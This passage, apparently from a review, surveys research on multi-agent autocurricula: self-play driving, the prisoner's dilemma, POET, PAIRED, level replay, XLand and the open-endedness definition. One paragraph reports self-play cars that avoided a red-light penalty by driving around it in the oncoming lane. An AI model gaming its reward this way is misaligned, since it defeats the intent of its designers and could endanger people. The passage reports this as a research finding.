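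The researchers tested this in a game called Clamity. An agent begins as a swimming clam larva and can settle at any time. Once settled, it cannot move but collects food on every remaining step. At one unit per step in a 250-step episode, an agent that settles on step 1 collects 249 units, and one that settles on step 15 collects 235. Training therefore pushes a lone agent to settle immediately. It never finds the rich patches of food more than ten steps away, where it would collect more in total despite settling later. A curiosity bonus led agents to the patches only occasionally.

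Clams that settle right next to each other collect nothing, so on a crowded island they gain by spreading out, and some reach the patches. The species trained with a changing population still swam to the patches when the researchers tested its members alone. Agents trained with a constant 32 clams per island also found the patches, but less consistently, and eventually went back to settling immediately. Crowding was therefore enough for the clams to find the patches, and the changing population seems to have kept them going there.

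Another of their games rewards division of labour. Two types of shrub suppress each other's growth. An agent's reward rises the longer it keeps eating one type and drops to the minimum when it switches. Agents that specialise in different types help one another, because each eats the shrubs that suppress the other's food. Four species with separate policies earned more, in total and per agent, than a single species. A single policy would have to contain both specialisms and a way to decide which agent takes which, whereas separate species can develop different specialisms from small initial differences.

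In both games, the designers knew the best solution in advance and were testing whether agents could find it. Competition for space produced the exploration in the first game, and cooperation between different partners produced the specialists in the second.

### Driving without human examples

Driving is a mixed-motive game because all drivers want to avoid a crash, but each also wants to get through the junction first. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a driving policy trained at Apple entirely by self-play in a simulator called Gigaflow. One network with six million parameters controlled up to 150 cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians at once in each simulated world. A full training run covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, and took less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors.

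The training used no recordings of human drivers, but the designers built a good deal of knowledge into the reward. Agents gained reward for reaching their destinations and staying in lane, and lost it for collisions, harsh acceleration and running red lights or stop signs. The weights on these terms varied at random between agents, so some drove cautiously and a few would drive against traffic. Each agent's input included its own weights but not the others', so the policy had to handle other drivers without information about their intentions.

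The policy outperformed the best earlier specialist systems on the CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax benchmarks. It had not trained on their test scenarios, although its training roads were altered versions of CARLA's maps. In a long simulation it averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents. American drivers average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash, but the comparison is rough because every other vehicle in the simulation ran the same policy with its settings adjusted for safety.

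Some skills appeared only after long training. When an obstruction forced several lanes into one, cars in the far lane could not merge reliably after 3 million kilometres of training, but could after 90 million. Merging is expected from agents trained to get past an obstruction without crashing. It was more surprising that the driving looked fairly human without any human examples, since many researchers had thought recorded data essential. Shared and conflicting interests on crowded roads plausibly explain the merging, and the mixture of driving styles plausibly explains some of the robustness, but Cusumano-Towner and colleagues did not separate these effects.

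Their work stayed in simulation and mostly left out perception. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that driving learned by self-play in simulation carries over to real-world camera observations after light adaptation.

### Why partners trained together fail with strangers

Agents that train together may settle on conventions as arbitrary as which side of the road to drive on. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players give each other limited hints about their cards. One pair of agents might learn that a hint about colour means "play this card", while another pair learns that it means "discard it". Both pairs can score highly, but a player from one would do badly with a player from the other. If there are ten equally good conventions and each pair settles on one at random, agents from different pairs will share a convention one time in ten.

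Self-play drivers develop such conventions too. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, followed the Gigaflow approach with a much smaller policy, trained on a map of Tartu, Estonia. They staged 63 encounters in which a car on a side road should have given way, at a line, to a car on the main road. None ended in a collision, but the car on the main road gave way 59% of the time. Hiding the lines from the policy changed who yielded in only one encounter. The cars had learned to avoid each other in a way that ignored the legal rule, which could be dangerous if the other driver is a human who follows it.

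A designer could have foreseen that cars would ignore the line, because the reward did not penalise doing so. A less obvious failure involved traffic lights. The simulator represented a red light as a line across the incoming lane, and some cars avoided the penalty by driving around it in the oncoming lane. However, the policy made turns from the correct lane in 127 of 128 tests.

A small amount of human data can move self-play towards human conventions. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, first trained a policy to imitate human drivers, then ran self-play with a penalty for straying too far from the imitator's action probabilities. Without human data, the self-play policy caused a collision in 2.1% of tests among recorded human traffic. Adding 30 minutes of human driving data reduced this to 0.7%, but the cars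 left the road more often, in 1.4% of tests instead of 0.6%. The share of fully successful drives barely changed, from 96.7% to 96.8%, so the human data seems to have mainly changed the type of failure.

Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* that self-play drivers overfit to the traffic they train with. They found that a simple program that follows its lane and checks for collisions does well on the main nuPlan benchmark, so high scores there are weak evidence of skill at dealing with other drivers. They built a harder test from 1,000 busy scenes and varied who drove the other cars. The table gives scores out of 100.

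| Driver being tested | Self-play traffic | Rule-based traffic | Recorded human traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained by self-play | 59.5 | 46.7 | 38.8 |
| Rule-based | 29.1 | 24.0 | 20.6 |
| Trained to imitate humans | 33.3 | 27.7 | 37.7 |

The self-play driver lost about 35% of its score when recorded humans replaced self-play traffic. Much of this drop may come from the recorded cars being harder to deal with, since they follow their old paths whatever the tested car does. The rule-based driver had no training partners to overfit to, and it still lost 29%. The imitator did better among recorded humans than in self-play traffic, which is stronger evidence than the self-play driver's drop that familiarity with the traffic matters. The self-play driver still had the highest score of the three in every kind of traffic.

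### Cooperation from varied co-players

Varied partners can also change whether agents cooperate. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues at Google (2026) studied the iterated prisoner's dilemma in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. In each of 100 rounds, two players choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other player gets −1. Defecting scores higher in any single round, and agents that learn independently often end up defecting in every round.

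Each learning agent played half its games against another learner and half against simple opponents with randomly chosen rules. A rule consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The learners had to infer from an opponent's moves which kind it was, and they came to cooperate with each other. They ended in mutual defection when the researchers removed the simple opponents, and also when the researchers kept them but identified each opponent at the start of the game.

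The explanation involves extortion. Suppose player A always defects after B has defected, but cooperates 80% of the time after B has cooperated. After the opening round, B averages 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6 by always cooperating, 0.3 by alternating, and 0 by always defecting. If B adapts to A during the game, it will learn to cooperate, and A will average 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2, twice as much as B.

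Weis and colleagues tested the steps separately. Agents trained only against the simple opponents learned to find a good response within a single game. New agents trained against a frozen copy of such an agent learned to extort it. When two extorters trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation. But with one of the two learning algorithms, some of these pairs later fell back into mutual defection.

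The variety of opponents produced this cooperation because it made adapting during a game worthwhile. The researchers had predicted the result from earlier work on extortion, but someone unfamiliar with that work might well have expected agents to cooperate more readily if they knew whom they were playing.

The experiments used small recurrent networks in a game with two possible actions, although VentureBeat described the method as training a language-model agent. Alexander Meulemans, one of the researchers, told VentureBeat that developers could reproduce the dynamics with standard reinforcement learning algorithms. This is plausible for language models, since they also adapt to what they read during a conversation, but the experiments did not test it. Language models start with human conventions learned from text, whereas these networks were trained only on the prisoner's dilemma.

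## Generating the environment: from POET to unsupervised environment design

An agent's task changes when its opponents or its environment change. Baker and colleagues varied the walls and boxes in hide-and-seek at random, and Hillis evolved the test sequences for his sorting networks. A program can go further and generate whole environments, such as terrains, mazes or racetracks, to suit an agent's current abilities. The generator then takes the opponent's place in the autocurriculum. An opponent of similar skill usually leaves the agent some chance of winning, but a generator can easily build a maze with no route to the goal. The methods below differ mainly in how they keep tasks difficult without making them impossible.

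### POET's terrains and walkers

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, trained simulated two-legged walkers on two-dimensional obstacle courses. A walker senses the ground through ten rangefinders and controls four joints. It earns reward for moving forward and loses 100 points if it falls, which ends the attempt. It solves a course by reaching the far end with at least 230 points. A short list of numbers describes each course's features, including its range of stump heights, range of gap widths and ground roughness.

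POET keeps a list of courses, at most 20 in the main experiments, and pairs each with its own walker. It starts with flat ground and an untrained network, then repeats four steps:

1. **Mutation.** The program copies courses whose walkers score at least 200 and changes some of their numbers, for example by making the tallest stumps 0.2 units higher.
2. **Filtering.** It tries a walker on each new course and discards the course if the score is below 50 (too hard) or above 300 (too easy). Among the rest, it favours the courses least like those it has already produced. When the list is full, the oldest course drops out.
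3. **Training.** Each walker practises on its own course. The training algorithm, called evolution strategies, tries 512 slightly altered copies of the network and moves the weights towards the copies that scored well.
4. **Transfer.** From time to time, the program tries every walker on all the other courses, both as it is and after one training step. If a visitor beats the resident walker, a copy of the visitor takes over.

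Wang, Lehman and colleagues then trained new walkers directly on courses that POET had solved, using the same training algorithm. The best scores from five attempts on each course were 17.9 with wide gaps, 39.6 on rugged hills and 13.6 with high stumps. The walkers learned to move forward and then stop in front of the first serious obstacle. Stopping is a local optimum because a walker just beginning to learn to jump will usually fall and lose 100 points.

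A hand-made curriculum did better. It began with flat ground and raised the obstacles in small steps towards the target course, using as much computation as POET had used to get there. Agents trained this way often solved courses in the easiest of three difficulty classes but failed in the two harder classes.

POET's advantage seems to come largely from transfer. In one run, a walker on flat ground learned to shuffle on its knees. POET copied it to a new course with small stumps, where the copy eventually learned to stand up and jump. POET then moved this upright walker back to the flat course, where it eventually scored 349. The kneeling walker reached 309 with the same amount of training. Without transfer, POET solved no courses in the hardest class.

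The comparison with direct training somewhat favours POET, because POET explores in many directions and the researchers chose the targets from courses it had already solved. Wang, Lehman and colleagues acknowledge that POET cannot guarantee reaching a target chosen beforehand. The runs without transfer avoid this problem and are better evidence.

Anyone could have listed the possible courses in advance, since a few numbers determine them all, but it would have been much harder to predict that practising on stumps would make a walker better at walking on flat ground.

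### What Enhanced POET changed

The original POET stopped producing new challenges after about 20,000 iterations because it had only a few types of obstacle to combine. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced the list of numbers describing the terrain with a small neural network that takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there. Mutations can add units and connections to the network, so the terrain can become more intricate as the run goes on.

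The program no longer had stump heights and gap widths to compare, so it needed a new way to tell whether a course was novel. The researchers had it compare how courses rank the walkers. Suppose three walkers finish in the order A, B, C on flat ground, which the program records as 0.5, 0 and −0.5. A slightly bumpier course that gives the same order is at distance zero from flat ground, however different it looks. But suppose C walks with one leg raised, which wastes energy on the flat but clears high stumps. A course full of stumps may reverse the order, which would put it at a distance of √(1² + 0² + 1²), or about 1.4, from flat ground.

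This measure requires no knowledge of terrain, so it could work for almost any kind of environment. On the original type of course, it needed 82% more computation than the hand-made measure to produce the same variety and difficulty. A stricter test for transfers reduced computation by about 20%.

The researchers measured progress by counting new courses that were neither too easy nor too hard for all the walkers so far and that the system later solved. In Enhanced POET, this count was still rising after 60,000 iterations, which took about 12 days on 750 processor cores. They expected it to level off eventually, because a two-legged walker can physically cross only so many obstacle courses. As in hide-and-seek, the designers' choice of world limited what the agents could learn.

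### Unsupervised environment design and PAIRED

POET's score limits of 50 and 300 suited one kind of walker, and another task would need different limits. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) looked for a more general rule and named the problem unsupervised environment design (UED).

In UED, the developer fixes an environment's actions, observations and rewards but leaves some parameters θ open, such as the positions of walls. Each choice of θ gives a complete environment, called a level. In the full definition, θ can also change at every time step, for example to represent gusts of wind pushing a robot. A UED method is a function Λ: Π → Δ(Θ), where Π is the set of possible policies and Θ the set of possible parameter choices. It takes the agent's current policy and returns a probability distribution over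 the levels to train on next. Domain randomisation, which chooses levels at random, is the special case in which Λ ignores the policy.

Another simple choice is to reward an adversary when the learner scores badly. Hillis's parasites followed this rule, and it worked because a good enough network can sort any sequence. In a maze, however, the adversary can succeed just by walling off the goal.

Dennis and colleagues' method, PAIRED, adds a second learner. An adversary network builds a level by placing the start, the goal and then the walls one at a time. Two agents, the protagonist and the antagonist, each attempt the level several times. The adversary's reward is the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return. The antagonist trains to increase this difference and the protagonist trains to reduce it.

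The difference is an estimate of the protagonist's regret. If U_θ(π) is the expected return of policy π on level θ, and π* is the best policy for that level, then regret is U_θ(π*) − U_θ(π). The table gives made-up scores for three mazes.

| Maze | Antagonist's score | Protagonist's score | Reward for PAIRED's adversary | Reward for an adversary that only minimises the protagonist's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
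| Difficult but solvable | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trivial | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.9 |

PAIRED's adversary gets the most reward for the difficult maze, because it gets none for the impossible maze or the trivial one. The other adversary gets the most reward for the impossible maze.

If agents earn more for finishing quickly, PAIRED also favours the easiest maze that the protagonist cannot yet solve. Suppose the protagonist fails on both a short maze and a long one, while the antagonist scores 0.9 on the short maze and 0.6 on the long one. The adversary earns more reward for the short maze, so it builds that one first. Once the protagonist has mastered it, the adversary has to build something harder.

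Dennis and colleagues tested the trained agents on unfamiliar mazes designed by people. PAIRED's agents solved two of these, Labyrinth and Maze, in 40% and 18% of attempts. Agents trained against the score-minimising adversary solved them in 10% and 0% of attempts, and those trained on random levels solved neither. In a separate test with a hopping robot, the score-minimising adversary reduced the robot's reward to zero when allowed to push at full strength. PAIRED's adversary kept the task feasible without any limit on its strength.

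### What the guarantee requires

PAIRED comes with a guarantee about the protagonist at equilibrium. If the three networks reach a Nash equilibrium, and the adversary and antagonist are together playing a best response to the protagonist, then the protagonist has a minimax-regret policy. This means that no other policy has a smaller worst-case regret:

π ∈ argmin_π max_θ [U_θ(π*) − U_θ(π)]

A policy with the smallest worst-case regret can differ greatly from one with the best worst-case score. Suppose policy A scores 0 on both of two levels, while policy B scores 100 on the first and −1 on the second. A has the better worst-case score, 0 instead of −1. But A's worst-case regret is 100 and B's is 1, so B is the minimax regret choice, and most people would choose it too.

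Under further conditions, a minimax-regret policy solves every level that any policy can solve. Every result must be either a success or a failure, and the spread of scores within each class must be smaller than the gap between the classes. There must also be a single policy that succeeds wherever success is possible. For example, suppose failure scores 0 and success scores between 0.6 and 1. A policy that always succeeds where possible has a regret of at most 0.4, while failing on any solvable level gives a regret of at least 0.6, so a policy that fails on a solvable level cannot have the smallest worst-case regret. If a slow success could score as little as 0.1, the argument would fail, because giving up on such a level might give a regret of only 0.1.

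The guarantee does not cover whether training will reach the equilibrium. PAIRED has three learners, and the firmest results about self-play apply only to two-player zero-sum games. The proof avoids this problem by treating the adversary and antagonist as one player, but in practice they learn separately and may coordinate badly. In *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) describe such a failure in a car-racing game. The adversary found tracks that happened to suit the antagonist, and training on them gave the protagonist habits that worked badly even on simple tracks. The tracks then became simpler over time.

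### Replaying and editing levels

A generator does not have to learn. *Prioritized Level Replay* (PLR; Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) generated levels at random and had the agent repeat the ones from which it seemed likely to learn most. PLR scores a level by how wrong the agent's value function was about its returns there. The reasoning is that an agent consistently fails levels far beyond its ability, so it soon learns to predict failure. On levels at the edge of its ability, its results vary and its predictions are often wrong.

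Scores go out of date as the agent improves, so PLR also favours levels it has not used for a long time. The probability of replaying a level is (1 − ρ)P_S + ρP_C, where P_S depends on the level's rank by score, P_C depends on the time since its last use, and ρ sets the balance. Suppose PLR last used the highest-scoring of three levels 10 episodes ago, the next 30 episodes ago and the lowest-scoring 60 episodes ago. With weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3 for rank, P_S is 55%, 27% and 18%, and P_C is 10%, 30% and 60%. If ρ is 0.1, the combined probabilities are about 50%, 28% and 22%.

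On Procgen, a set of 16 video games with randomly generated levels, PLR significantly improved performance on unseen levels in 10 games. Combined with an earlier method that alters the images an agent sees, it raised test returns by 76% over standard training.

Jiang, Dennis and colleagues noticed that PLR could be seen as a form of UED with two teachers, one generating levels at random and the other choosing which to repeat. At equilibrium, the random teacher's levels move the agent away from a minimax-regret policy. Their version, Robust PLR, still plays the random levels to score them, but updates the policy only on levels chosen for replay. In the car-racing game, it trained on half as much data as ordinary PLR and still drove significantly better on copies of 20 Formula One circuits. In mazes, both versions of PLR clearly outperformed PAIRED after 250 million steps, even when PAIRED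 had 3 billion.

Replaying old levels closely resembles training against past versions of an opponent in self-play, and PLR selects levels much as prioritised fictitious self-play selects opponents.

Random generation becomes less useful as the agent improves, because a random arrangement of walls is rarely an interesting maze. Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues therefore combined replay with POET's mutation in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022). Their method, ACCEL, starts with simple levels, such as empty rooms. After the agent trains on a level, ACCEL makes a few small changes to it, such as adding or removing a block, and keeps the new level if its estimated regret is high. This relies on similar levels having similar regret.

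ACCEL's agents solved 53% of test mazes an order of magnitude larger than those in training. PLR's agents solved 25%, and the other methods failed. The successful agents roughly followed the left-hand wall, while Robust PLR's agents in the earlier study had learned to follow the right-hand one. Nobody had programmed either rule, but wall-following is a well-known way through such mazes, so an expert could have predicted it.

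The researchers also tested ACCEL on POET's walking task. The table shows how often walkers solved various test courses.

| Test course | PLR | ACCEL |
|---|---|---|
| Stumps | 4% | 44% |
| Gaps | 20% | 61% |
| Rough ground | 23% | 73% |
| Stairs (absent from training) | 2% | 12% |
| Standard mixed course | 21% | 65% |
| POET's hardest class | 1% | 12% |

ACCEL built levels about as complex as POET's with less than 0.5% of the simulated experience. It produces a single walker for all courses, whereas each of POET's specialists masters only one. This breadth reduces the walker's performance on difficult courses. When Parker-Holder and colleagues recreated six of POET's hardest settings, ACCEL's walkers had low success rates, although the test was harsher than POET's own because the exact terrain changed with every attempt.

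### Whether the estimates measure regret

Nobody can calculate true regret in a complicated environment, because that would require knowing the best possible policy for every level. Robust PLR and ACCEL instead estimate it from the agent's own value function. One estimate, positive value loss, averages the amounts by which results exceeded predictions. Another, MaxMC, subtracts the return the agent predicts on a level from its best return there so far.

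Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tested both estimates on 2,500 levels of a simulated robot-navigation task, spread evenly from levels the agent never solved to levels it always solved. MaxMC correlated slightly with the success rate, and neither estimate reliably identified the levels that the agent solved only sometimes. Agents therefore spent much of their training on levels they had already mastered.

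Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the value function is at fault, because a robot with a limited view cannot predict its return well. If the robot always solves a level, for a return of 1, but predicts only 0.7, MaxMC gives that level a score of 0.3 although the robot has nothing left to learn there. On a solvable level where the robot has always failed, its best return so far is 0, so MaxMC gives a score of zero or less even though the true regret is 1.

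Rutherford and colleagues proposed scoring levels by learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. The same quantity explains why an agent trained by policy gradient learns nothing from tasks at which it always or never succeeds. They interpret p as the chance of a useful success and 1 − p as the room for improvement. The table compares learnability with true regret for a solvable level where success earns 1 and failure earns 0.

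| Success rate p | True regret, 1 − p | Learnability, p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

True regret is highest on solvable levels where the agent always fails, while learnability is highest where it succeeds half the time. (Researchers use similar scores to reward language models for setting themselves problems of medium difficulty.)

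Their method, Sampling for Learnability, typically tries the agent on 5,000 random levels and keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability. The agent trains on a mixture of these and new random levels for 50 updates before the program selects again. To test robustness, the researchers generated 10,000 solvable levels and measured each agent's success on the levels where it did worst. On this test, Sampling for Learnability beat PLR and random levels in single-robot navigation and two grid-world tasks, and beat ACCEL where they compared the two. With several robots sharing a space, the existing UED methods did no better than random levels, and Sampling for Learnability outperformed them all.

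A program given the true value of 1 − p and restricted to solvable levels matched Sampling for Learnability in single-robot navigation, so the results do not count against regret itself. Unlike that program, the new method does not require knowing which levels are solvable. But it applies only to tasks with a clear success or failure, and it requires a fast simulator for all the extra attempts. It also depends on random generation, which may hardly ever produce a valid level when there are very many possible levels.

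### When regret cannot fall

Training on the environments with the highest regret can fail even when regret is measured perfectly. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a T-shaped maze with a goal at the end of one arm. The agent cannot see which arm, and receives a reward of 1 for choosing correctly and −1 for choosing wrongly. The best it can do is guess, for an average reward of 0, whereas a policy that knew where the goal was would receive 1. Training therefore cannot reduce the agent's regret below 1. In the ordinary mazes available to the same adversary, the reward for success is at most 0.9, so regret never exceeds 0.9. An adversary that maximises regret will show the agent only T-mazes, and the agent may never learn to solve the others. Its policy still satisfies the minimax-regret guarantee, because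 its worst-case regret would be 1 even if it solved every ordinary maze.

They confirmed this in a game with 64 levers, one of them correct. In some levels the agent can see which lever is correct. In others it has to guess, and the rewards and penalties are ten times as large. Guessing earns 10 × (1 − 63)/64, or about −9.7, on average, which gives a regret of 19.7. When the correct lever is visible, regret is at most 2. Robust PLR trained almost entirely on the guessing levels, and its agent then failed even when it could see the correct lever.

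Their remedy, ReMiDi, trains the agent in stages. After the first stage, it excludes levels that the agent cannot tell apart from earlier ones, and looks for the highest regret among the rest. It leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged in situations from earlier stages, so the original guarantee still holds. In the lever game, the ReMiDi agent chose correctly every time the answer was visible.

Beukman and colleagues designed these tests to cause stagnation, and they say it has not been a major problem in most existing benchmarks, partly because current estimates of regret are too inaccurate to find the worst levels consistently. Better estimates could make stagnation more common. Learnability has a similar weakness. An agent that guesses at random in a T-maze succeeds half the time, which gives the maze the highest possible learnability, 0.25, although the agent has nothing to learn there.

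Researchers have not settled on one score. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) seeks better estimates of regret, while *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) selects levels by learnability. *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses positive value loss, one of the two estimates that Rutherford and colleagues criticised. *DiscoGen* (2026) generates machine learning research problems for AI systems to solve, including problems in UED, where the starting code is Sampling for Learnability.

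### Varying the opponent and the environment together

In a competitive game, the difficulty of a level also depends on the opponent. Suppose an agent has a regret of 0.6 against a fast opponent on an open map and 0.1 against the same opponent in a maze. Against a cautious opponent, its regret is 0.1 on the open map and 0.6 in the maze. The average regret is then 0.35 for each map and each opponent. A program that chose maps and opponents separately would score them all equally and miss the two combinations from which the agent has most to learn.

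*MAESTRO* (Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues, 2023) addressed this by choosing the environment and co-player together. It outperformed several strong alternatives in two-player games with discrete and continuous controls. Its minimax-regret guarantee covers only two-player zero-sum games at equilibrium, so it does not resolve the difficulties that arise with more players or mixed motives.

Other projects generate the environment together with the task or the policy. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) pairs each level with a task instead of keeping one task throughout training. In *COvolve* (2026), language models write both the environments and the policies that must handle them.

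## Open-ended task generation with large models

POET and PAIRED generate environments automatically, but only from a space their designers defined, such as obstacle courses or mazes. Researchers first responded by building far larger spaces, in which the goal varies as well as the terrain. Later they had language models write new tasks as code. Most tasks in a very large space are useless to any particular agent, so the method for choosing among them matters a lot.

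### XLand

In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) trained agents in XLand, DeepMind's simulated 3D environment. An XLand task consists of a world (terrain and objects), a goal for each of up to three players, and the policies of the other players. Goals consist of simple relations, such as "near", "on", "seeing" and "holding", combined using "and", "or" and "not". In hide-and-seek, for example, one player's goal is to see the other, whose goal is to stay unseen. A player earns a reward of 1 for each time step its goal is true, up to 900 in a two-minute game.

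A program proposes tasks at random and filters them. The agent plays each task ten times, and so does a control policy that acts at random. With the thresholds that Stooke and colleagues give as examples, a task has to meet three conditions:

- The agent never scores more than 450, or the task is too easy.
- The agent beats the control by at least 2 points in all ten games, or the task is too hard.
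- The control averages less than 5, or luck is enough.

The thresholds evolved during training, as the reward weights did in Capture the Flag. When the researchers removed only the filter, performance fell by about 65%.

DeepMind (2021) trained five generations of agents, with each new generation learning at first from the best agent of the previous one. It reports that each agent in the last generation played about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds. The final agent earned some reward in every test task that a human could solve. This required only one successful time step out of 900, so the agent's average of 585 on a set of hand-written tasks is more informative.

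Those tasks included hide-and-seek and Capture the Flag, neither of which the agent had played in training. Parts of hide-and-seek were familiar, though, because the agent had played games that required it to see another player who was pursuing a different goal.

In one test, the agent had to reach an upper floor in a world without ramps, a kind of world the training generator never produced. It threw objects around until a slab landed, probably by luck, against the upper floor. It then froze the slab in place with a gadget and walked up it. Stooke and colleagues suggest that the agent may have been looking for a hidden ramp, or may just have had a habit of moving things around when nothing else worked.

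Another task rewarded the agent for keeping a ball off the floor at the bottom of a slope without holding it. The fourth-generation agent repeatedly lifted and dropped the ball, scoring only while it fell. The fifth-generation agent threw the ball up the slope and blocked it with its body, which is closer to what a person would do.

### The Adaptive Agent

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) added hidden rules to XLand. Under one rule, a yellow sphere and a black cube might vanish when they come close together and leave a purple cube. The agent may not know the rule, so it has to experiment. The rules raised the number of possible tasks above 10⁴⁰, and the researchers drew a pool of 25 billion of these tasks.

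The Adaptive Agent, or AdA, attempts each task several times, keeping its memory when the world resets between attempts. Its network weights stay fixed during testing, so any improvement comes from what it remembers. To choose training tasks, the researchers tried an extended version of XLand's filter and a version of Robust PLR, the regret-based replay method. Both did much better than random selection, and replay did best. The tasks grew more complex during training, although neither method was designed to select for complexity.

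AdA improved with further attempts on more than 80% of the test tasks. On 30 hand-written tasks, it improved over successive attempts about as quickly as human players did, although the players reported lag, which makes the scores themselves harder to compare. Networks of the same size did better when they trained on the pool of 25 billion tasks than on one of 200 million. But humans could solve a few tasks that AdA could not, including one that required using one object to move another, which hardly ever came up in XLand. AdA's abilities still depended on what its designers' generator tended to produce.

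### Asking a language model what is interesting

XLand's filter tests whether a task is learnable, but many learnable tasks in a vast task space are pointless. For example, an agent could spend its whole training kicking a ball into a goal from slightly different positions. *OMNI* (2023) therefore uses a language model to identify interesting tasks, on the theory that the model has learned from text what people find interesting. This worked better than choosing tasks at random or by learning progress alone.

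Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, had language models write the tasks as well. Their program keeps an archive of tasks that agents have learned or failed, and repeats this cycle:

1. **Retrieval.** The program picks a task from the archive at random and finds the ones most similar to it.
2. **Proposal.** A language model reads these and describes a new task in words.
3. **Coding.** A model writes the task in Python for a physics simulator, including the scene, the reward and a separate test of success. If the code fails to run, the model sees the error message and tries again, up to five times.
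4. **Check for interest.** A model compares the task with similar ones in the archive, and the program discards it if it adds nothing new.
5. **Training.** A simulated robot trains on the task by reinforcement learning, starting from the policy that solved the most similar earlier task.
6. **Test.** The success code decides whether the robot has learned the task. After a failure, the model can revise the task. If the robot keeps failing, the task enters the archive as a failure.

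In one run, robots learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments. The model then proposed a bridge with both, and the policy trained on the moving bridge learned to cross it after more training. After a robot failed to push a box to a target on a moving platform, later platform tasks had no box.

Robots in that run learned 16 tasks and failed 6. The code that checked for success agreed with human judges only 72.7% of the time, so a few of the 16 may be mistakes. Faldor and colleagues also ran 200 cycles without training, treating every task as solved. The starting tasks contained no moving objects, yet the model introduced moving platforms, buttons and levers. This is good evidence that the model can generate varied tasks, but it does not show that a robot could learn them. Each robot mastered only its own task, and the researchers did not test whether its skills carried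 over to other tasks.

### Hide-and-seek with pretrained agents

A pretrained model can also be the player. *AgentGarten* revisited hide-and-seek in a turn-based version with one hider and one seeker, both based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The agents see only rendered images and act by writing short Python programs. After every five games, each side reviews what it saw and did and adds lessons to a written "playbook" for the next round, while the model's weights stay fixed.

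| | Agents in 2019 | Pretrained agents in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Starting point** | Random weights | GPT-6 Astra with an empty playbook |
| **Observations** | Positions and other data about objects | Images |
| **Shelters appear** | After about 25 million games | Within 20 games |
| **Ramp use appears** | After about 100 million games | Within 50 games |

*AgentGarten* warns against treating these numbers as a ratio of learning efficiency, since the 2019 agents had to discover what objects were for and the new ones already knew. The comparison also relies on a single recorded run. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* suggests that the original agents needed so much experience because their reward was only indirectly related to the behaviour it produced. A seeker that falls short of a wall gets the same score as one that never finds the ramp. A pretrained agent can see from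 the images that it fell short, and in one game a seeker moved the ramp closer and tried again.

GPT-6 Astra's training data very likely included descriptions of ramps and forts, and perhaps of the 2019 experiment itself. The milestones in the comparison are shelters and ramps, which the 2019 designers had expected, and do not include box surfing, which they had not. The comparison therefore shows that pretraining can greatly speed up the discovery of strategies people would think of, but it provides no evidence about strategies they would not.

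The same procedure improved results in four other worlds. For instance, two cars swapping ends of a one-lane bridge needed 71 seconds in the first round and 41 in the fourth. But each round had only one game, and scores could vary widely. An agent driving a wheel loader scored 30, 0, 30 and 90.9. The team built its worlds one at a time, with coding agents doing much of the work. The team considers generating worlds the easy part, and wants automatic checks on whether a world is solvable, whether careless strategies fail in it, and whether lessons from one round carry over to the next.

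### Defining open-endedness

Researchers had long used "open-ended" loosely for processes, such as evolution, that keep producing interesting new things. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, made the term precise by introducing an observer who watches a system's products and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting product T after seeing the first t products. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

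- **Novelty.** For every t and every T > t, there is a later product T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. Something harder to predict is always still to come.
- **Learnability.** Whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. Seeing more products always improves the prediction.

Hughes and colleagues apply this to the Adaptive Agent. The products are copies of the agent saved during training, and the observer is a person predicting what each copy can do. The error rates below are made up.

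| Copies seen so far | Error for the 30th copy | Error for the 40th copy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 35% |
| 20 | 10% | 25% |

The errors rise from left to right, which indicates novelty, and fall from top to bottom, which indicates learnability. In reality, AdA's novelty began to level off after about a month of training, so Hughes and colleagues call it finitely open-ended over that horizon.

Television static fails the first condition because, once the observer knows it is random, later pictures are no harder to predict than the next one. A television that keeps jumping to unrelated channels fails the second because the earlier channels do not help the observer predict the next.

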